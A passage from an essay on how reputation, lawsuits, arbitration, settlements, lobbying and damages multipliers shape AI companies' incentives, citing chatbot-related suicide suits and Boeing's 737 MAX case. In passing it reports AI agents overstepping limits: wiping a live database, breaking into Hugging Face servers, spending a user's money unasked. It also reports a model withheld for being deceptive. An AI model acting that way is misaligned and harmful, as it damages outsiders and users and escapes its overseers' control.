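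If this is right, the law has to provide almost all the deterrence against harming outsiders. Armour and his co-authors concluded on the economics site VoxEU that regulators should penalize such harm much more heavily than harm to customers. In the 1990s, pollution law did not look like a dependable substitute for the deterrent effect of lost trust. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) could explain very little of why some polluters paid more than others.

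### Whom do AI agents harm?

The same company can harm customers one month and outsiders the next. The table sorts some of the incidents from earlier sections.

| Incident | Victim | Relationship to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot gave the wrong refund rule | Jake Moffatt | Customer |
| A coding agent wiped a live database | PocketOS | Customer |
| An agent cancelled a gym booking | The person at the head of the waitlist | Outsider |
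| Claude sent a false tip | Philadelphia police | Outsider |
| OpenAI's agents broke into servers | Hugging Face | Mostly an outsider |

If this pattern holds, OpenAI should lose more trust by misleading its chatbot's users than by hacking a company most of them have never heard of. Hugging Face has some connection to OpenAI, because AI developers publish models on its platform, but it is not one of the customers OpenAI depends on for revenue.

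The comparison with pollution may understate the harm to AI companies' reputations, though. When an agent breaks into a stranger's servers, buyers learn something about the product itself, which they don't when a paint company poisons a river. A business deciding whether to give an OpenAI agent its passwords could reasonably worry that the agent would misuse them. OpenAI can answer that no customer could buy the main model behind the attack, and some buyers may even have been impressed. Still, an AI company's reputation probably suffers more from harm to outsiders than a paint company's does, but nobody has measured how much more.

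### What studies of AI incidents have found

Few studies have yet examined how share prices respond when an AI system does harm. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found an average short-term loss of 21.04% of market value, about eight times the fall that Armour's team found for harm to customers or investors. But the study covered only five companies, so one firm in serious trouble for other reasons could account for much of the result.

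*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Tianqi Jiang and others, which found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. Investors had presumably taken the risk into account.

Ceccarelli and Wang Renjie (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made investors reconsider what AI might do to every company. Over the next two weeks, shares in companies with poor environmental, social and governance ratings did 4 percentage points worse than shares in companies with good ones. The gap came mainly from the social ratings, especially those for data privacy and security. Investors were reacting to possible future harm rather than to an incident, but the result fits the older findings because the data at risk often belong to customers.

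*RealHarm* (2025), a review of published chatbot failures, counted reputational damage in almost 90% of cases and legal liability in just over 10%. These figures are weak evidence that public opinion affects companies more than the courts do, because failures that embarrassed nobody would rarely have made it into the collection. In about a fifth of the cases with reputational damage, the consequences were severe, and the company often took the chatbot offline. Withdrawing a chatbot is a real change of conduct, but a parcel company can do it much more cheaply than OpenAI can withdraw ChatGPT.

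Companies' disclosures to investors can suggest which harms they expect to pay for. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger's team compared 1,901 AI incidents with the companies' filings before and after each one. The filings mentioned the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The researchers think it more likely that harms to society cost companies almost nothing than that companies fail to report the cost, but they can't tell which is true.

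They had to leave out OpenAI because it is privately held and doesn't make these filings, though their databases link it to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. It also has no daily share price to study. Its value becomes public only occasionally, when investors buy in or staff sell shares, and by then many other things have changed.

A scandal's effect on an AI laboratory's value is hard to detect in the share prices of its listed shareholders. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a laboratory worth $800 billion. If a scandal cut the laboratory's value by 5%, the shareholder would lose $10 billion, or about 0.3% of its own value. Large companies' shares often move by more than that in a day for no obvious reason.

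### Anger that arrives as a lawsuit

The economists' method can also miss some effects of public anger. If voters are furious with a polluter and an elected attorney general sues it, the method counts the damages as a legal penalty and may still put the reputational penalty at zero. The pollution studies show that people seldom punish polluters as customers, but public opinion can still affect polluters through the law, since it helped to produce the environmental laws.

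AI companies can face the same kind of pressure. After the attack on Hugging Face, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, two senators proposed a new crime, and California sued, although almost no voters had personally lost anything. Earlier laws were already affecting how OpenAI described its work. In May 2026, two months before the attack, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices fitted California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European code of practice.

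There is some evidence that harms to outsiders become costly to a company once somebody can make it pay for them. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger's team also found that before 2024, companies' filings did not mention the relevant risk in 85% of incidents where an AI system had demeaned or stereotyped a social group, compared with 3% since then. The drop came around the same time as both new European rules and the boom that followed ChatGPT, and the researchers cannot separate their effects.

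Staff, business customers and investors can act on public anger too. A researcher can resign, a bank can insist on stricter contract terms, and a fund can offer less for the company's shares. Most of these decisions are private, so outsiders tend to learn about them only if the company changes course and explains why.

### What changed after the summer of 2026

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a valuable model it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain said the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back.

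Public anger was not part of that explanation, but it may have influenced the standard the model had to meet before release. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns, and that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. However, OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, whereas a company that wants credit usually announces such a decision itself. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions would also have annoyed paying customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back even without public anger.

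The decision also followed from a policy OpenAI had announced on August 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking as reasons for caution. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

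There is little sign that departing users drove these decisions. OpenAI said on September 29 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in total; a year earlier, ChatGPT alone had just over 800 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* puts OpenAI's revenue from July to September at almost three times the year-earlier figure, even though the attack happened at the start of that period.

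OpenAI's revenue may have stalled later. Fortune's December article *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* reported that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". If the stall is real, anger might have contributed, but the stall started more than two months after the attack, and strong competitors are an obvious alternative explanation. OpenAI also didn't have the model it had meant to sell in October, so its caution may partly explain the stall.

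The agreements to let outside assessors work inside the companies look more like an effect of reputation. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and on September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's and points out that "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". OpenAI matched its rival's promise within weeks, presumably because it cares which of them looks safer.

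Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six people from METR employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named METR and three other groups. California sued that day, but the lawsuit cannot have prompted the agreements, because one of the groups had announced its agreement three days earlier. California's investigation, which began in September, may have had some influence.

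Concern for OpenAI's reputation may well have prompted Altman's promise, but the company delivered less than he had pledged. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, got places for six people for four months, within agreed limits. When OpenAI explained the programme, it cited its commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord and, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's pledge.

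Both companies' revenues were growing when they made these pledges. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Anthropic took in $17 billion from July to September, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%.

Anthropic faced a more direct attack on its reputation on November 18, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signers ranged from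 safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

There is no sign that Anthropic has restored the commitments or postponed the share sale in response. Its published revenue figures stop at the end of September, too early to show whether customers cared. The signers can hurt Anthropic mainly by making it harder to recruit researchers or by worrying investors. If the sale goes ahead, economists will be able to use a daily share price to study one of the leading laboratories.

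### Does anger reward silence?

People can only be angry about incidents they have heard of, and they often hear of them from the company responsible. OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack and Claude's false tip to the police both became known this way. A developer that had the same problems and said nothing would have avoided the embarrassment. Honest companies may therefore get more of the blame, and others may learn to keep quiet.

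Suppose a company would lose $100 million by admitting an incident, or $400 million if it were caught hiding it. If it cared only about money, it would stay silent whenever it thought the chance of discovery was below 25%. Companies seem to volunteer very little to investors. In Allmendinger's data, their filings reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

But hiding an incident can make the eventual damage to a company much worse, as it did for Cruise, which lost its permits. The research on fraud suggests that this is partly because markets punish companies most heavily for wronging their investors. A listed company's reputation may hardly suffer when its agent harms a stranger, but if the company then misleads its shareholders about the incident, it has wronged them too. This raises the penalty for hiding an incident but not the chance of getting caught, which may be low for many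 AI incidents.

Mandatory reporting can make silence riskier, because a company that hides an incident also breaks the law. It is also fairer to honest companies, which stand out less when their competitors must report incidents too. It has worked in American mining, where injuries fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings, according to a study cited by Allmendinger and colleagues.

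The rules for AI still have large gaps. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls can count only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might not have qualified as a critical safety incident under these definitions.

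The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public. Confidentiality lets a company report honestly without attracting press coverage. But customers and voters cannot react to reports they never see, so such a system relies entirely on the regulator.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC require public reports instead, modelled on its rule that listed companies must report important cyberattacks within four days. The new rule would not apply to OpenAI while it stayed private. A very large listed company might also decide that a break-in at another firm was too small to matter to its own investors.

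Whistleblowers can expose some of what companies leave out. California's act protects employees who work on managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. But employees of AI companies often own shares in them, so they can lose money as well as their jobs in a scandal.

Outside assessors don't have that problem if they own no shares, and they may be allowed to speak publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let the group explain the conditions and limits of its work. Still, an assessor that publishes something damaging may not be invited back. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a placement of only six weeks.

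## What can a wealthy defendant do that others cannot?

Once an incident becomes public, the people it harmed can sue. For most of them it will be their first lawsuit, while the company's lawyers may be handling dozens of similar ones. Marc Galanter, an American law professor, argued in *Why the "haves" come out ahead* (1974) that this difference can matter more than the legal rules. He called people who seldom go to court "one-shotters" and parties that fight many similar cases "repeat players". *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, by Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, describes his article as perhaps the most influential in the study of law and society.

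A repeat player has often written the contract that governs the dispute. It can reuse its legal research across cases, which spreads the cost, and it can accept losing some cases if it does well overall. It can also try to shape the law, as well as the financial outcome, by settling cases that might set a bad precedent and taking promising ones to judgment.

Suppose a family has a 50% chance of winning $2 million from an AI company. Leaving out legal fees, the claim is worth $1 million to the family. But a win would also set a precedent that costs the company $20 million in later cases, so a trial costs the company $11 million on average (0.5 × $22 million). Any settlement between $1 million and $11 million leaves both sides better off. The family may gain a lot, but later claimants lose the chance of a precedent they needed and have no say in the settlement.

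Rich companies are not always repeat players. A start-up might have billions of dollars and no experience of being sued. OpenAI has that experience, having faced 13 new complaints in one week of October.

### How often does the stronger side win?

According to *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts*, American governments have generally won more often in court than businesses, and businesses more often than individuals. But in a 1987 study of nearly 6,000 state supreme court decisions from 1870 to 1970, Stanton Wheeler and colleagues found that stronger parties had an advantage of only about five percentage points.

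Win rates are a poor measure of this advantage because they leave out settlements. Suppose a company faces 100 claims and would lose 40 of them at trial. If it fought them all, it would win 60%. If it settled 30 of the 40 losing claims and fought the rest, it would win 60 out of 70, or 86%, even though it would still pay 40 claimants.

*A Classic at 25*, a look back at Galanter's article, argues that success in court has relatively little to do with why the "haves" do well in life. That seems right for many harms caused by AI agents, because nobody sues the company over them.

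### Arbitration and the $100 limit

A company can start limiting its liability when a customer signs up. Its terms of service may cap what the customer can recover and require disputes to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case, usually in confidence and with very little right of appeal.

In December 2024, a Texas mother known as A.F. sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that Character.AI's companion chatbots had encouraged her autistic son to harm himself. Google and the founders asked the court to send the case to arbitration, arguing that the terms of service bound the parents even though they had not signed them, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025). The parents replied that the defendants had left them no practical choice but to let an arbitrator decide whether the arbitration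 clause applied, according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025).

A.F. told senators in *Testimony of A.F.* (2025) that Character.AI's contract, which her son had supposedly accepted at 15, capped the company's liability at $100. She said the company warned of years of appeals if she refused to arbitrate, then would not take part in the arbitration she started. Character.AI has denied claiming that the $100 limit applied to her case.

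An arbitrator later found that one child's claims fell outside the arbitration clause, and in October 2025 a judge allowed them to continue in court (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025). The defendants lost the argument, but it delayed the case by seven months.

Other customers have to arbitrate their claims instead of taking them to court. National Law Review's *Arbitration Unlocked* (2026) describes a class action over allegations that the gaming platform Roblox secretly collected children's data. A federal court in California sent the case to arbitration because users had received conspicuous notice of Roblox's terms.

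An arbitration clause generally binds only people who accept it, so it would not stop Hugging Face, or the stranger on the gym waitlist, from suing a developer. But wronging outsiders like these damages a company's reputation less than wronging its own customers.

### Who holds the evidence?

The defendant usually has the best record of what an AI system did. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and she sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. Garcia (2025) told the same Senate hearing that Character.AI claimed his last messages were trade secrets, and that she still could not see them.

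A judge can order a company to hand over such records, sometimes quickly. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The following week, a judge told OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Unlike her, the victim of an unknown agent may not have a lawyer or know which account to ask about.

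Even when both sides have the log, they can count different things in it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide to him 1,275 times and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted. All these figures could be correct. A jury would also need to know what ChatGPT wrote in the last conversations and what, if anything, OpenAI did about the flags.

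OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, as Booth (2025) reported in *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology*. It argued, among other things, that he had broken the terms of service by using the chatbot while under age. That argument is weaker if OpenAI could have foreseen that teenagers would ignore the terms.

Besides holding evidence themselves, defendants can demand it from the families suing them. Futurism reports that OpenAI's lawyers pressed the Raines for a list of people at Adam's funeral, along with eulogies, photos and videos. A.F. told senators that Character.AI had made her son give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against his carers' advice.

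A company accused of causing a death has a legitimate reason to look for other causes, and the mourners might have included useful witnesses. But every demand also makes it more expensive and more painful for a family to continue. In a 1988 memo, a lawyer for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds wrote that the company had won its cases through a strategy of making its opponents spend all their money.

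### Motions, experts and appeals

A defendant can ask a judge to dismiss a case early, arguing that the claimant would have no right to a remedy even if every allegation were true. If the judge agrees, the defendant avoids a trial and most of the demands for its internal documents.

Character.AI tried this against Garcia with a free-speech defence. The defence failed at that stage, although the Free Speech Center at MTSU notes that Judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. She also allowed the claims against Google to continue. Her ruling on product liability may have been the most useful one for other families. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her finding that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in its design rather than from the ideas it expressed.

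OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If other judges accept that description, claimants may have to prove negligence. OpenAI can reuse the argument in every chatbot case, which is one of the economies of scale Galanter described.

The law professor Eric Goldman expected Conway's decision to attract more claimants' lawyers but warned that early wins might give them false hope (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). More suits followed, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause one against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). More recently, OpenAI asked a Florida court to throw out a suit over the university shooting, arguing that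 it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

A claimant who survives these motions needs expert witnesses. In a case like the Raines', a psychiatrist might have to explain why the chatbot, rather than something else in the boy's life, led to his death, and an engineer would have to describe a safer design. A judge can exclude an expert whose methods seem unreliable, and losing that expert may end the case. Suits over AI agents will need people who can explain why a model acted as it did, and many of the best qualified work for AI companies.

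Appeals help wealthy defendants mainly through delay. A federal defendant has no automatic right to appeal as soon as a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, so most appeals come after a verdict. In 1994 a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Exxon appealed until 2008, when the US Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million. A company can earn a return on its money while it appeals, but a claimant with medical bills may have to settle for less.

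### Settling before there is a precedent

Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google in January 2026, so she never had to fight an appeal. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the settlement as an agreement "in principle". The court dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC17 News reports that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available.

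Other lawyers can still cite Conway's rulings, but they don't bind other judges, and no appeal court will review them in Garcia's case. The public doesn't know how much the defendants paid. The families may have received more than a jury would have awarded them, and received it years sooner, so it would be unfair to criticise them for settling.

Character.AI had already changed its product in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits probably contributed, but regulators, legislators and journalists were also pressing the company.

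*Raine* has not ended this way. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, combined it with other cases from San Francisco and Los Angeles for pretrial purposes, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). There were 13 cases according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), or 12 according to other reports. By August a new judge had approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the claimants, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

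The families gain some of a repeat player's advantages by coordinating. They can share documents and experts, and their lawyers learn from each case. Galanter asked whether one-shotters could improve their position by organising this way.

Coordination also delayed the cases. One claimant's lawyer objected to it, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the cases had to stop until the court assigned a trial judge. More than 15 months after the Raines sued, the families were still fighting OpenAI in San Francisco. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes one parent, Charbel Habib of Lebanon, whose son Mathias died at 15.

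OpenAI could settle with all these families, but it would still face state attorneys general, who have less reason than a bereaved parent to accept a secret payment. Bernard and Hendrix expect courts in nine states to consider many of the same claims. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. With cases in so many courts, the company will find it hard to prevent any judge from setting a precedent.

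### Boeing's three agreements

A large company may be able to negotiate with prosecutors too. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automated system, MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Nobody had chosen to crash the planes, so the deaths raised much the same problem as harm by an AI agent.

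Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States because two of its technical pilots had misled the aviation regulator about MCAS. As with Cruise, the charge was over what people had told officials. The Boeing case never went to trial.

| Agreement | Conviction | Criminal fine | Money for victims' families | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | None if Boeing kept its promises for three years | $243.6 million | $500 million | No independent monitor |
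| July 2024, rejected by the judge | Guilty plea | Another $243.6 million | For the judge to decide | Independent monitor |
| May 2025 | None | Another $243.6 million | A further $444.5 million | Consultant hired by Boeing |

The first agreement was worth more than $2.5 billion, but about 70% of that was compensation for airlines that had bought the planes. In May 2024 prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because of how it considered diversity in choosing the monitor. Under a new administration, prosecutors agreed to drop the case. O'Connor disagreed that this served the public interest, but he allowed it in November 2025 because the law gave him little power to refuse.

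The only individual whom prosecutors charged was Mark Forkner, one of the two technical pilots. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

That acquittal is also the best argument for the agreements. Prosecutors might well have lost a trial, and the families would then have got nothing from the criminal case. A conviction can also badly hurt people who did nothing wrong. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002 and thousands of people lost their jobs, but the Supreme Court later overturned the verdict. Boeing is a major military supplier, and a conviction could have put its government contracts at risk. Few officials would worry about losing a small company that made the same argument. AI developers that supply the government may have bargaining power more like Boeing's.

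### Asking for a different law

Galanter's repeat players also lobby. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI laboratories wanted a liability exemption and that it would be a mistake to give them a "blank check". He repeated the point on television a few days later, saying the laboratories could slow down any time they wanted (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

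Bessent seems to have overstated what the AI labs had just asked for. Bracken (2026) reports in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to slow down and for the government to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The likely purpose was to let competitors agree on safety measures without breaking antitrust law. Such a waiver would not stop Hugging Face from suing OpenAI. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had also tried to put an AI antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill.

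The accusation fits OpenAI better, because it backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for certain disasters if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Those developers would not be liable for ordinary negligence, even when the harm was enormous. Anthropic opposed the bill.

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state ones, could protect companies more broadly. The law professor Zephyr Teachout lists it among the industry's demands in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), along with immunity from laws against collusion and a regulator that deals only with AI. Most of the rules claimants rely on are state law, including negligence, product liability and California's AB 316. The protection would depend largely on the federal law's wording, because Congress could override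 state AI statutes without affecting ordinary negligence claims.

The case for a single national standard is reasonable, since a developer cannot easily build a different model for each state. But a company might get state rules removed without any serious federal rules to replace them.

AI companies and their investors have plenty of money to spend on influencing AI laws. Leading the Future, a political group that favours national rules over state ones, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards. But money doesn't guarantee success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill's ban on enforcing state AI laws.

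A narrower protection might do some good. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. Companies would have less to lose by reporting honestly, much as American pilots have long been able to avoid some penalties by reporting their own mistakes. The policy would be much harder to justify if it also took away victims' right to sue.

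### Why lawyers look for rich defendants

Despite these advantages, an injured person is often better off suing a wealthy defendant than a poor one. American lawyers commonly take injury cases for about a third of what the client recovers and charge no fee if they lose. A family with no savings can therefore hire an excellent lawyer, but only if the defendant has enough money to justify the lawyer's risk.

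A lawsuit by authors against Anthropic shows how well group claims can work when the law sets damages per work. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training AI models on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The judge then allowed authors to sue as a group. Federal copyright law usually lets a court award, without proof of what the author lost, between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. With about 480,000 books, Anthropic faced a minimum of around $360 million and a theoretical maximum of $72 billion. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before legal fees.

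Very few of those authors could have afforded to sue Anthropic alone over one book. Because the case was a class action, a judge had to approve the settlement, which made its terms public, unlike those of the Garcia settlement. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. The settlement still let Anthropic avoid an appeal ruling on the piracy claims.

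People harmed by AI agents will often find it harder to copy the authors' approach. Each author could point to much the same act and claim a fixed amount under the statute. An agent that damages a thousand businesses may do something different to each one, and in a negligence case every business would have to prove its own loss.

### Do juries punish the rich?

Juries tend to make larger awards against companies than against individuals. Companies often complain that juries treat them as "deep pockets" and make them pay because they can afford to, but the difference may partly reflect the different kinds of accidents companies are involved in.

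In experiments published in 1996, the psychologist Robert MacCoun tested the effects of wealth and corporate status separately. Mock jurors read about injury cases in which the defendant was a poor individual, a rich individual or a corporation. They treated corporations more harshly than individuals, but rich individuals no more harshly than poor ones. So the jurors seemed to be reacting to something about companies other than their money.

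One plausible explanation is that people expect a company to know more and take more care than an individual. In 1989 Valerie Hans and David Ermann found a similar difference when they attributed the same careless act to either a Mr Jones or the Jones Corporation. People might expect especially much of an AI developer, because it employs many of the world's experts on its own product.

MacCoun's experiments are evidence against the idea that a jury will find a defendant liable simply because it is rich, though they have the usual limits of mock juries. A company's wealth can still matter in court. In many states, jurors may consider it when they set punitive damages, since a sum that would deter a small firm might not deter a large one.

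### When nobody can pay

The alternative to a wealthy defendant may be one with no assets. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run an agent on it, and the developer then has no account to suspend or logs to hand over. The operator might also rent a server under a false name.

Suppose such an agent destroys $3 million worth of a company's data. A lawyer who charges one third of the award and has a 40% chance of winning the full amount from a large developer would earn $400,000 on average. If the defendant is instead an anonymous operator with $15,000, there is only a 10% chance that the operator will be found, and then a 90% chance that the lawyer will win. The average fee falls to $450 (0.9 × 0.1 × $15,000 ÷ 3). No lawyer would take the second case for a share of the award, even though it is much stronger in law.

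The victim could try suing the developer that released the model. But the developer did not choose the task or the agent's permissions, and it may be in another country. It could also argue that it could not monitor or stop the agent once someone else was running the model, though the victim might reply that this was a reason to take more care before release.

Bankruptcy can protect an operator even if the victim finds them. American bankruptcy law cancels many debts, but not those for "willful and malicious injury". In 1998 the Supreme Court held that this exception does not cover injuries caused by carelessness or even recklessness. An operator who carelessly let an agent destroy the data might therefore owe nothing after going bankrupt, though one who told it to would probably still owe the money.

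OpenAI or Google could pay for ordinary losses in full, however hard their lawyers fought, but even a large company can run out of money if the harm is catastrophic. If an operator has no money, a court can do little to compensate the victim, and prosecutors will struggle to punish an operator who did not intend the harm.

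## How large must a penalty be to change a rich company's conduct?

Whether a rich company takes more care after paying for an accident depends on how the payment compares with the cost of preventing the next accident, and on how likely the company is to pay at all. Economists have a simple rule that combines these two factors.

### Why damages equal to the harm are often too low

Suppose an AI agent will do $10 million of harm unless its developer spends $5 million on better monitoring. A developer that knows it will have to pay for the harm buys the monitoring and saves $5 million.

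Now suppose that only one in four such harms leads to a payment. The developer then expects to pay $2.5 million on average (0.25 × $10 million), which is half the price of the monitoring. It therefore skips the monitoring to save $5 million, and other people lose $10 million.

For the developer to bear the full cost, its expected payment must equal the harm. If H is the harm, p is the chance of having to pay and D is the damages, then p × D = H, so D = H/p. Here the damages should be $40 million ($10 million ÷ 0.25). *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) applies the same rule to a loss of $10,000 and finds that the damages should be $30,000 if victims sue only a third of the time.

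One in four isn't an especially gloomy figure, since a case can fail at any step between the harm and the payment.

Tiny harms need far larger multipliers. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission. Hardly anyone would sue over that amount. If one customer in a thousand sued, the rule would require damages of $31,430.

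American courts deciding on punitive damages look mainly at how badly the defendant behaved. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award them only when the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2012) thinks an earlier escape from liability justifies them even if the conduct was not egregious. The economists' approach would favour honest AI developers. A developer that promptly reports its own agent's attack is very likely to face a claim, so it would owe little more than the harm, while one that kept quiet would owe a multiple of the harm if it were found liable.

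### When a multiplier backfires

Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that the law almost never needs this multiplier. One reason is that a clear standard of care can provide much of the deterrence. If the developer can escape liability by buying the monitoring, any damages above $20 million will persuade it to do so, because a one-in-four chance of paying $20 million has an expected cost equal to the price of the monitoring. Cooter, in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, similarly recommends that courts typically impose the smallest punishment that deters.

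Craswell also points out that badly behaved defendants are usually more likely to be punished. Suppose monitoring cuts the expected harm from $10 million to $6 million, and cuts the developer's chance of paying for it from 50% to 10%. Without any multiplier, the developer's expected payments fall from $5 million to $0.6 million, a saving of $4.4 million, which is slightly more than the $4 million of harm prevented.

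With AI agents, the relationship may be reversed, because monitoring creates evidence. Suppose instead that a developer with monitors has a 50% chance of paying and one without them has a 10% chance. Monitoring then raises the developer's expected payments from $1 million to $3 million. Quadrupling damages for all developers makes the problem worse, because it widens the gap from $2 million to $8 million.

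A court could correct this by multiplying damages by ten for the developer without monitors and by two for the developer with them, but it would have to know both probabilities. It is probably easier for a legislature to require monitoring and punish companies that fail to keep logs.

### The nine-to-one limit

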